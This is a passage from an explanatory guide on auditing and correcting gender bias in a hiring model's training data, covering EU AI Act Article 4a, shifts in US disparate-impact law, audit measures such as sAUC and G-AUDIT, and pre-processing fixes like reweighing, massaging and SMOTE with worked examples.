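Sometimes an auditor needs the sensitive data, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, allows for this. Article 10 requires the providers of "high-risk" systems to look for harmful biases in their data and to prevent and correct them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that systems for filtering job applications are high-risk. A provider is roughly the organisation that develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, so a firm that builds its own hiring model and uses it is both.

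In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5), which permitted the use of sensitive data, with a broader version in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must still obey the GDPR and also meet six conditions.

| Condition | What it would mean for the firm |
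|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job | Consider clustering or statistics first, and show why they are not enough |
| Technical limits on re-use, and up-to-date security and privacy measures | Replace names with codes, and keep ethnicity out of the recruiters' software |
| Strict, documented control of access | Name the few people who may see the data, and bind them to confidentiality |
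| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | Take legal advice before letting an outside auditor see the data |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Expect to ask again for a later audit |
| A written record of why the data were necessary | Explain why nothing less sensitive would have worked |

Paragraph 2 of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply, and the use must also be strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The regulation's introduction gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, which could exclude some groups from a service even if the law doesn't class the tool as high-risk.

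Paragraph 2 allows an employer that buys a hiring model to collect ethnicity data to check the model for bias, but it states that it creates no duty to do so. This gives employers a reason not to check, since checking involves paperwork and may reveal bias. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant will find it hard to prove a pattern of bias if nobody has measured it.

Data protection authorities wanted the permission kept narrow. The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) on the draft came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. They supported the extension in principle, because undetected bias can harm more people than the audit exposes. But the draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and they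 feared that organisations would abuse the exception for systems that posed little risk. They also asked for examples and said the wording left unclear whether paragraph 2 created a duty.

The final text restores strict necessity, lists the relevant kinds of bias and settles whether there is a duty. It gives less guidance on when clustering or a set of statistics is good enough to rule out using sensitive data. The European Commission and the EDPB have been working on joint guidelines that will cover bias detection. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in 2026 that the two bodies could adopt a final version by the end of that year.

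Article 4a already applies so that providers can prepare, but the duties it supports start later. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. If the firm introduced its model in November 2027 and did not significantly change the design afterwards, Article 10 might never apply to the model.

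### Where US law stands

American law has long recognised "disparate impact", a rule under which an employer can be liable for a practice that harms a protected group even if nobody intended it. In *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Knappenberger (2026) describes how these cases have worked under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The applicants show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, but the applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these rules cover AI hiring tools. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act.

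The federal government turned against this approach in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they based liability on effects alone and pushed employers towards decisions based on race. Knappenberger reports that the office would treat workplace requirements as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. Under that standard, the firm's model would be hard to challenge even if it passed women half as often as men. Other agencies also abandoned disparate impact, including the Education Department (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026) and the Federal Trade Commission (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

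The EEOC has moved in the same direction. It sent a plan to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. News came in December 2026 that it had voted 2–1 to stop collecting the figures on workers' race and sex that employers had reported under a 1966 rule. The agency had used these figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, according to Hsu (2026) in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*.

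These decisions change what federal agencies enforce, but they don't repeal the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue, and the courts will decide how much of the Justice Department's view to accept. Some local rules also remain, such as New York City's, which has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. American employers therefore still have reason to measure their results by group.

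Using the group data to correct a model is legally riskier than using them to test it. The same 1991 law forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate cut-offs for men and women would probably break this rule. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and that it had none. But the Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

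This makes some corrections safer than others. If an audit shows that counting only unbroken years of work shuts out women with career breaks, the firm can change that rule for every applicant before it uses the model. Giving women's files extra weight in training is harder to classify, because the finished model may treat all applicants alike even though the firm used sex to weight the training data.

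## Auditing the data for missing groups, biased labels and proxies

Before training a model, the firm can audit its 1,000 files for bias against women in four steps. It compares each group's share of the files with its share of the population, compares how often each group has the favourable label, tests how well the other features predict an applicant's sex, and has independent assessors relabel a sample. The first three are quick calculations, but only the fourth gives direct evidence of whether the recruiters were right.

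### Group shares and label rates

Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *From Bias to Accountability*, describe an audit of AI that works with maps and location data. The auditor first counts how often each group appears in the data and compares this with the real population. Women make up 40% of the firm's files but half of the qualified people in the area, a shortfall of ten percentage points. If the firm compared its files with last year's applicants instead, it might find no shortfall, because the same women may have stayed away in both years.

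Next, the firm compares the labels. Recruiters marked 25% of the women and 50% of the men suitable, a ratio of 0.5. Under the 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, in the 1978 guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. With the men's rate at 50%, the women's rate would have to be at least 40% to meet the rule.

Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. If recruiters had passed 6 of 12 men and 2 of 8 women, the ratio would also be 0.5, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.75. Chance can't plausibly explain the firm's own gap of 25 percentage points. If recruiters passed men and women at the same underlying rate, random variation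 in 1,000 files would typically produce a gap of about three points.

The EEOC planned to withdraw its part of these guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the withdrawal taking effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Whatever its legal status, the ratio is still a useful warning sign for an auditor. But the firm can't use it to determine why the rates differ, because readings A and B both produce a ratio of exactly 0.5.

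### How well the other features reveal sex

In the third step, the firm trains a model to predict each applicant's sex from everything else in the file, then tests it on files held back from training. Ceccon and colleagues call the resulting AUROC score the sAUC, with "s" for "sensitive attribute".

The firm can work out the score for a single feature by hand. A fifth of the women mention a women's club or college, and no man does. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the model ranks them correctly if the woman mentions such a club or college. If she doesn't, it ranks them at random and is right half the time. The sAUC is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Other features will raise the score. To find out which ones matter most, the firm can repeatedly remove the feature most closely related to sex and retrain the model.

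### Having a sample relabelled

The firm draws 50 files at random from each of four groups: men marked suitable, men marked unsuitable, women marked suitable and women marked unsuitable. Two assessors then judge all 200 without seeing the recruiters' marks or the sex field, which takes 40 hours.

Suppose they agree with nearly all the favourable marks, but find 17 suitable applicants among the 50 rejected women and one among the 50 rejected men. If the same rates hold for all 300 rejected applicants of each sex, the recruiters turned down about 102 suitable women and 6 suitable men. The sample is small, so the true number of women could easily be from 60 to 140, but that is still far more than the number of men. By these estimates, the recruiters missed half of the suitable women and 2% of the suitable men, much as in reading B.

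The sample includes rejected men to check whether the assessors simply have a lower standard than the recruiters. If the assessors had also passed 17 of the men, a lower standard might explain the results, and the 17 women they passed would be weaker evidence of bias.

### The Data Bias Profile

Relabelling is expensive, and Ceccon and colleagues have tried to get some of the same information from the data alone. Their Data Bias Profile is a short numerical summary that could accompany a dataset, with one measure for each of the three faults they study. The measure for proxies is sAUC.

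The representation difference measures underrepresentation by subtracting the disadvantaged group's share of the data from the advantaged group's share. For the firm it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The measure compares the groups with each other, not with the population, so an auditor also needs to know each group's share of the population. A minority that makes up 10% of both the population and the files has a representation difference of 0.8, even though it is not underrepresented.

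The measure for label bias, the separation difference, is more complicated. The auditor trains a model on the recorded labels and checks how often it gives a person with a favourable label a higher score than a person with an unfavourable one. If some of the women's labels are wrong, the model should find the women harder to sort. In the firm's case, with "suitable" meaning "marked suitable", the calculation compares two pairs of probabilities:

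cross-group difference = P(suitable man outscores unsuitable woman) − P(suitable woman outscores unsuitable man)

within-group difference = P(suitable man outscores unsuitable man) − P(suitable woman outscores unsuitable woman)

The separation difference is the average of the two, and tied scores count as half.

To see what it can detect, suppose that 80% of truly suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones have strong CVs, whatever their sex. Suppose too that the proxies in effect give the model each applicant's sex. The model then scores applicants by the share of favourable marks among people of the same sex with the same kind of CV.

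| | Reading A: marks right | Reading B: half the suitable women turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Men's scores, strong and weak CVs | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Women's scores, strong and weak CVs | 0.57 and 0.08 | 0.40 and 0.10 |
| Suitable man outscores unsuitable woman | 96% | 92% |
| Suitable woman outscores unsuitable man | 64% | 64% |
| Suitable man outscores unsuitable man | 80% | 80% |
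| Suitable woman outscores unsuitable woman | 80% | 70% |
| Separation difference | (0.32 + 0)/2 = 0.16 | (0.28 + 0.10)/2 = 0.19 |

The results are nearly the same, although reading B contains 100 wrong labels and reading A contains none. Most of the separation difference comes from the women's lower scores, which occur whether fewer women are suitable or the recruiters were unfair. The within-group figures differ, at 80% and 70%, but correct labels could also produce 70% if CVs were a poorer guide to women's ability than to men's. If the features did not reveal sex at all, the separation difference would be zero in both readings, because in reading B its two halves would cancel out.

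Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. They also give no thresholds for when a measure is too high. When they deliberately damaged their datasets, each measure rose with the kind of damage it was meant to detect and stayed fairly steady under the others, except that the separation difference hardly changed on the COMPAS data. The profile is therefore useful for comparing datasets, but a single high value is weak evidence of bias.

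### What happens when researchers damage the data on purpose

Ceccon and colleagues measured how much harm each fault does when added only to the training data. They used seven datasets, one of which has two protected attributes, giving eight settings. They trained an ordinary model, with no fairness correction, ten times in each setting. The table shows the equal opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

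| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Undamaged data | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped | sAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (US communities), non-White | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
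| Folktables (employment), non-White | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German (credit), 25 or younger | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap only for women in Adult and women in the X-ray data. It slightly narrowed the gap in two other settings. Flipping labels did much more harm. Mislabeling a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the data, and mislabeling all of them raised it to 0.55.

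The four settings with an sAUC above 0.9 also had the four largest gaps once all the favourable labels were wrong. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies one at a time, wrong labels widened the gap less. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that can't distinguish two groups applies what it learned from the wrong labels to everyone. On Folktables, flipping the labels of non-White people also lowered the true positive rate for White people, so the gap stayed small partly because both groups did worse.

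Ceccon and colleagues then combined the faults. They flipped a fifth of the favourable labels and found that, in six of the eight settings, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out altogether than when it was included. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't justify leaving the group out.

The researchers warn readers not to use their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Carefully labelled data about disadvantaged groups are usually scarce, and the researchers recommend using such data for testing first and training second. If the firm had reliable labels for only 40 women with foreign degrees, it would learn more by testing the model on their records than by adding those records to the training data.

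### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) showed what can go unnoticed without such tests. In 2017 they tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries for the test. Three people labelled each photograph for skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision.

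| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The usual test sets would have largely hidden a high error rate for darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government dataset of 500 public figures, only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. Misclassifying a third of them would have added about 1.5 percentage points to a program's overall error rate.

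Too few dark-skinned faces in the training data could plausibly have caused the errors that *Gender Shades* found. People often cite the paper as proof of this, but nobody outside the companies could check, because the companies didn't disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru did examine one rival explanation, that poor photographs caused the errors. In the South African pictures, which were of consistent quality, the programs still misclassified 24% to 36% of darker-skinned women and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men.

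These findings don't necessarily conflict with the experiments on removing groups. If a degree is as strong a sign of ability in a woman as in a man, a model can learn its value from men's files alone. Representation in training should matter more where the same features mean different things in different groups, as they may in faces. Even then, the effect is worth measuring, since removing every image of very dark skin from Fitzpatrick17k barely changed the gap.

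### Would more data help?

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error rate into three parts, each with its own remedy. Auditors can use this split to find out whether more data would help before paying for it.

| Part of the error | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The model depends too much on which people happened to be in the training data | More people, especially from the group with more errors |
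| Bias, in the statistical sense | The model is too simple to fit the group's pattern | A more flexible model |
| Noise | The recorded features don't settle the outcome | New features |

To estimate what more people would achieve, the analyst trains the model on random subsets of increasing size and plots each group's error rate on data held back for testing. Such curves usually fall steeply at first and then flatten out:

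error rate = *α* × *n*^(−*β*) + *δ*

Here *n* is the number of training cases from the group, *α* and *β* describe how quickly the errors decline, and *δ* is the level where they stop declining. Suppose the labels are trustworthy and the firm's model misses 30% of suitable women after training on 100 women's files and 25% after 400, and that the fitted curve is 20% + 100%/√*n*. Another 1,200 women's files would lower the rate only to 22.5%. If the men's curve levels off at 12%, a gap of eight points will remain no matter how many files the firm collects. The firm should try a more flexible model, then check what the form leaves out about women.

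Chen and colleagues found examples of both situations. When they predicted book ratings from reviews, the errors were larger for books by women, and they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented sex might eliminate the difference. On the Adult dataset, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%, but the curves suggested that gaps of about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates would persist even with unlimited data. The researchers then looked at which people the model still misclassified. Among managers and executives, it missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, so a more detailed breakdown of managerial jobs might help.

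A group's size alone is a poor guide to how accurate a model will be for it. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes on 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 70.8%. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which shows where extra data or new features might help.

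This method assumes the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues exclude historical label bias from their study. If the firm drew its curves using the recruiters' marks, it would learn how many files the model needs to imitate the recruiters. It should therefore do the relabelling first.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

So far the audit has looked only for sex, a trait the firm already had reason to worry about. A model can also rely on incidental details of how the data was collected, which researchers call shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that searches for them. The team is from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's publication in July 2026.

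G-AUDIT gives every recorded trait two scores. Utility is the amount that knowing the trait reduces uncertainty about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label ∣ trait)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For sex and the recruiters' marks, the score is 0.971 − 0.925 = 0.046 bits, so knowing an applicant's sex removes about 5% of the uncertainty about the mark. The published scores also include a correction for chance. Detectability measures how well a second model can infer the trait from the data that the main model will see. A trait is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a model can't use a trait it can't detect, and a trait with no link to the label doesn't help it predict the label.

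The researchers tried this on a public collection of 25,331 skin images for training models to recognise cancer.

| Trait | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized all the images to the same size, but a model could still infer the original height. Height and year probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. If one clinic sees more cancers, a model can gain accuracy by recognising that clinic's images, then fail elsewhere. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed these proxies.

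In a second test, on doctors' notes, the model had to recognise stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three kinds of language, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Race and sex could still matter, because specialty was linked to both: all the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In the third test, on 34,386 intensive care records, some of the most detectable traits were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

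To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial marker that was easy to detect and matched the label to a chosen degree. They trained a model on these data, then tested it on data where the marker's relationship to the label was reversed. For markers about as informative as the worst real traits, the model's AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since real shortcuts are rarely so easy to detect and rarely reverse completely.

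The firm could run the same analysis on which recruiter read each file, which office received it and whether software had to scan it. But a trait with high scores isn't necessarily a flaw. Relevant experience, for example, should have high utility and detectability in a hiring dataset. Drenkow and colleagues say someone who knows the field must decide which traits are legitimate.

The order of cause and effect also affects the calculation. In medical images, the disease affects the image, so a model might seem to detect a trait when it has only detected the disease. The researchers therefore measure detectability separately for each label. The firm shouldn't do so, because its recruiters read the CVs before choosing the marks. Suppose men and women have equally strong CVs, but recruiters accept weak CVs only from men. Among accepted applicants, those with strong CVs are then more likely to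 be women than those with weak CVs, even though CV strength is unrelated to sex in the files as a whole.

Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* introduced AEquity, another tool for detecting and reducing bias in health datasets, in September 2025. There is still no agreed standard for such work. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review of public collections of scans, found no established checklist for judging them as training data, so it used seven bias categories of its own.

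An auditor should also test the tools used to detect bias. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines several methods of finding shortcuts in medical images, and when its developers tried them on data that contained no bias, some reported bias every time. The firm can run a similar check by randomly shuffling the sex field among its 1,000 files, which destroys any real link between sex and the marks. If a method keeps reporting bias across repeated shuffles, the firm should ignore its results on the real files.

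## Correcting the data by weighting, resampling, relabelling and transforming

After its audit, the firm has good evidence for reading B, in which the recruiters turned down half of the suitable women. The most reliable repair would be to have the assessors relabel the other 800 files, which would take another 160 hours. Quicker methods, which researchers call pre-processing, alter the training data by formula before the model learns from them. They change how much each file counts, how often it appears, its label or its features. Each method assumes something about how the data went wrong, and if that assumption is false, the method can make the data worse.

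### Reweighing

The best-known method is reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe alongside several alternatives. It gives each file a weight that sets how much the file counts in training. If sex and the recruiters' marks were unrelated, women marked suitable would make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the files. They actually make up 10%. The weight is the expected share divided by the actual one:

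w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

| | Files | Calculation | Weight | Weighted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men marked suitable | 300 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Men marked unsuitable | 300 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Women marked suitable | 100 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Women marked unsuitable | 300 | 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.8 | 240 |

The weighted rate is now 40% for both sexes. During training, a mistake about a woman marked suitable counts 1.6 times as much as before. The firm changes no labels, and it needs to know people's sex only while it trains the model. The open-source library AIF360 includes a ready-made version of this method.

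The rate is 40% because Kamiran and Calders assume that favourable decisions are limited, as when a bank can make only so many loans. Their methods therefore keep the total number of favourable labels at 400. In reading B, 500 applicants are suitable and the true rate is 50% for both sexes, so reweighing makes the two groups' rates equal but leaves both ten percentage points too low.

This weighting doesn't correct underrepresentation either, since women still count as 400 of 1,000. If half of next year's applicants will be women, the firm can also multiply the women's weights by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and the men's by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83.

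Weights become unreliable for small groups. If the firm treats the 40 women with foreign degrees as a separate group, and only 2 of them have favourable marks, each of those two gets a weight of 0.04 × 0.4 / 0.002 = 8. Anything unusual about them then has a large effect on the model.

The same formula can correct for differences between the people who label the data. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a hospital survey in which one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, so patients in that interviewer's region look more anxious. The firm could likewise replace sex with recruiter in the formula, provided it had assigned the files to recruiters at random.

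### Allowing for the recruiters' errors

*Recovering from Biased Data* weights the files differently, to match the true rate instead of the recorded average. It assumes that the men's labels are right and that equal shares of men and women are suitable, so the women's odds of a favourable mark should match the men's. The men's odds are 300 to 300 and the women's are 100 to 300. Each favourable mark for a woman therefore gets a weight of 3 and every other file keeps a weight of 1, which makes both weighted rates 50%.

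To compare the two methods, suppose again that 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones have strong CVs, and that the model can in effect infer each applicant's sex from proxies. In reading B, 200 women have strong CVs and 160 of them are suitable, but recruiters marked only 80 as suitable. A model that outputs only yes or no will reject all 200, because they have 120 unfavourable marks and only 80 favourable ones. After reweighing, the favourable marks count as 128 and the unfavourable ones as 96, so the model accepts all 200. The table shows the scores each method produces.

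| Applicants | True chance of being suitable | No correction | Reweighing | Women's favourable marks tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, strong CV | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Men, weak CV | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Women, strong CV | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Women, weak CV | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Reweighing has the unwelcome side effect of lowering the score of men with weak CVs from 0.20 to 0.14. The firm interviews anyone with at least a one-sixth (about 0.17) chance of being suitable, so it would reject all 300 of these men, including 60 who are suitable, even though the men's labels were correct. A firm that reweighs its data should check its cut-off against the assessors' labels before using it.

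Tripling the women's favourable marks doesn't change the men's scores. It puts both groups of women on the correct side of 0.5, which is all that the paper's proof guarantees, but the women's scores are still wrong. If the recruiters rejected half of the suitable women regardless of what else was in their files, the firm can make a simpler correction by leaving the training data unchanged and doubling the women's scores, which gives exactly 0.80 and 0.20. But it would then have to use each new applicant's sex in the decision, which is legally risky.

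Neither correction is safe if the labels are right. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about reweighing, using the example of depression after childbirth. If a minority group really has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighing lowers the group's predicted risk and the model misses more of the group's cases. If doctors have overlooked many of the group's cases, the recorded rate is too low and reweighing may correct part of the error. These possibilities correspond to the firm's readings A and B.

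Weighting can also fail when two faults in the data offset each other. Suppose that a quarter of men and a quarter of women are suitable. Of 80 women, 20 are suitable, but 40 of the 60 unsuitable women never apply, and recruiters turn down 10 of the suitable ones. The data then contain 10 favourable labels among 40 women, a rate of 25%, the same as the men's. Every weight is therefore 1, and the firm corrects nothing even though half of the suitable women have the wrong label.

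Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a different picture of the recruiters. They assume that the people who assign the labels try to be accurate but have a bias that multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Their procedure searches for the factor that would undo this:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
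2. Compare the share of women it passes with the share of all applicants it passes.
3. If the women's share is lower, raise a number *c*, which starts at 1. Women's favourable marks get the weight *c*/(1 + *c*) and their unfavourable marks 1/(1 + *c*), while all the men's files get 0.5.
4. Retrain the model and repeat until the shares match.

When *c* is 3, the women's weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and their weighted rate is 50%, the same as the men's. But the assumption about the recruiters doesn't quite fit reading B. Turning down half of the suitable women cuts the odds by a factor of 6 for women with strong CVs (from 4 to 0.67) but by a factor of only 2.25 for women with weak CVs (from 0.25 to 0.11), so no single value of *c* can reverse both cuts.

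Jiang and Nachum tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, where they knew the right answers. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2". A model trained on the damaged labels read 88.2% of new digits correctly. When they weighted the training examples, it read 96.2% correctly, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels. But they had given the procedure the true share of 2s, which is 10%, whereas an employer seldom knows the true share of suitable applicants.

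### Relabelling

Kamiran and Calders also propose a more direct method, which they call "massaging". It changes some of the disadvantaged group's labels to favourable ones and the same number of the other group's labels to unfavourable ones. The number of labels to change in each group is

M = gap in rates × women × men / everyone = 0.25 × 400 × 600 / 1,000 = 60

The firm first trains a model on the existing labels to rank the applicants. It then changes the labels of the 60 highest-ranked women marked unsuitable and the 60 lowest-ranked men marked suitable. Men now have 240 favourable labels out of 600 and women 160 out of 400, so both rates are 40%, as with reweighing. These 120 changes are the fewest that equalise the rates and keep the total number of favourable labels at 400. Choosing people near the decision boundary limits the loss of accuracy, because the model's predictions for them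 were the least certain.

The two rates don't measure whether the new labels are right. In reading B, the 60 promoted women all have strong CVs, but only about 40 of them are suitable. The 60 demoted men are exactly the suitable men with weak CVs, so all 60 of their new labels are wrong. Relabelling therefore raises the number of wrong labels from 100 to about 140 in reading B, and from 0 to 120 in reading A.

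Massaging also removes the favourable label from every man with a weak CV who had one, so the model learns that such men are never suitable, when a fifth of them are.

If the firm is confident in reading B, it can promote 100 women and demote nobody, which brings both rates to 50%. About 67 of the 100 promotions would be right, compared with 33 if it chose the women at random. The data would still have 67 wrong labels, fewer than before.

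Another drawback of changing labels, Jiang and Nachum warn, is that a court might treat it as training on falsified data, whereas weighting leaves the original records intact. A firm that relabels should keep the recruiters' marks in a separate field and record who or what changed each one.

### Resampling and synthetic records

Some learning procedures can't use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders build a new dataset in which each group has its weighted size: 240 men marked suitable, 360 men marked unsuitable, 160 women marked suitable and 240 women marked unsuitable. In uniform sampling, the firm draws this many files at random from each original group and may draw the same file more than once. This serves the same purpose as reweighing, but the result depends partly on chance, so the firm should repeat the draw a few times and check that the model stays much the same.

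Preferential sampling, like massaging, uses a ranking. The firm deletes the 60 lowest-ranked men marked suitable and the 60 highest-ranked women marked unsuitable, then copies 60 files near the boundary from each of the other two groups. In reading B, about 40 of the deleted women had wrong labels, so the number of wrong labels falls from 100 to 60 without the firm relabelling anyone, which is a clear advantage over massaging. But the method also deletes all the suitable men with weak CVs, so it harms the model's treatment of such men in the same way as massaging.

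Copying a file many times encourages a model to memorise that person. SMOTE, which Nitesh Chawla and colleagues published in 2002, generates new records instead. It picks a record, finds similar ones with the same label, chooses one of them at random and creates a new record with values between theirs. Suppose two similar women are marked suitable, one with four years of experience and a test score of 70, the other with eight years and a score of 80. A new record a quarter of the way from the first to the second has five years and a score of 72.5. The firm could add 200 such records to the 100 real ones, which would bring the share of women marked suitable to 300 of 600.

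Chawla and colleagues designed SMOTE for rare outcomes, such as fraud, and it doesn't correct wrong labels. The 100 suitable women recruiters turned down would still be labelled unsuitable. The new records would also resemble only the women recruiters had liked. If recruiters rejected every woman with a career gap, none of the 200 new records would include a career gap.

More elaborate generators learn the patterns in a whole dataset and produce new records from them. They have the same weakness, because a generator trained on the recruiters' marks learns the recruiters' preferences. Synthetic records can help protect privacy or smooth out a small sample with sound labels, but they contain no new evidence about who can do the job.

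### Changing the features

Other methods keep the labels unchanged and try to stop the model from telling men and women apart. The simplest is to remove proxies, which are features correlated with the protected attribute. In experiments by Kamiran and Calders, deleting only the protected attribute from Dutch census data reduced the gap in a model's favourable predictions from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points, but doing so made little difference on three other datasets. They therefore also tried removing the most closely correlated features, one after another.

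Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, worked out when it would be safe to stop correcting the data. Suppose a model passes 25% of women. To break the 80% rule, it would have to pass more than 31.25% of men. Someone could then guess people's sex from the model's results, choosing "man" for those who pass and "woman" for those who fail. These guesses would be wrong for 25% of women and less than 68.75% of men, so the average of the two error rates would be below 46.9%. If nobody can guess sex from the remaining features with an average error that low, no model that uses only those features can pass 25% of women and break the rule. Few sets of CVs would meet this standard, because a coin toss has an error of 50%, and a set fails if sex can be guessed from it only slightly better than that.

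Feldman and colleagues also propose a way to keep a feature while removing its link with sex. Software libraries call it the disparate impact remover. It replaces each person's value according to that person's rank within their own group:

1. Find the person's rank, for example the 98th percentile of men.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group.
3. Replace the person's value with the median of these. With two groups, this is the midpoint.

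In their invented example, women's scores on a college admission test average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A man who scored 500 is two standard deviations above the men's average. The woman at the same rank among women scored 750. The repair gives both of them the midpoint, 625. Afterwards, the two groups have identical distributions, with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, and everyone keeps their rank within their own group.

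The firm can also repair the values only partially. If λ is the amount of repair, from 0 to 1, the new value is (1 − λ) × old value + λ × fully repaired value. With λ = 0.5, the man's score becomes 562.5 and the woman's 687.5.

The method assumes that people with the same rank within their own groups are equally good, and that any difference between the groups is measurement error. This may be reasonable for years of unbroken employment, which understate what parents and carers can do, but it would be a mistake for a typing test on which one group really was faster.

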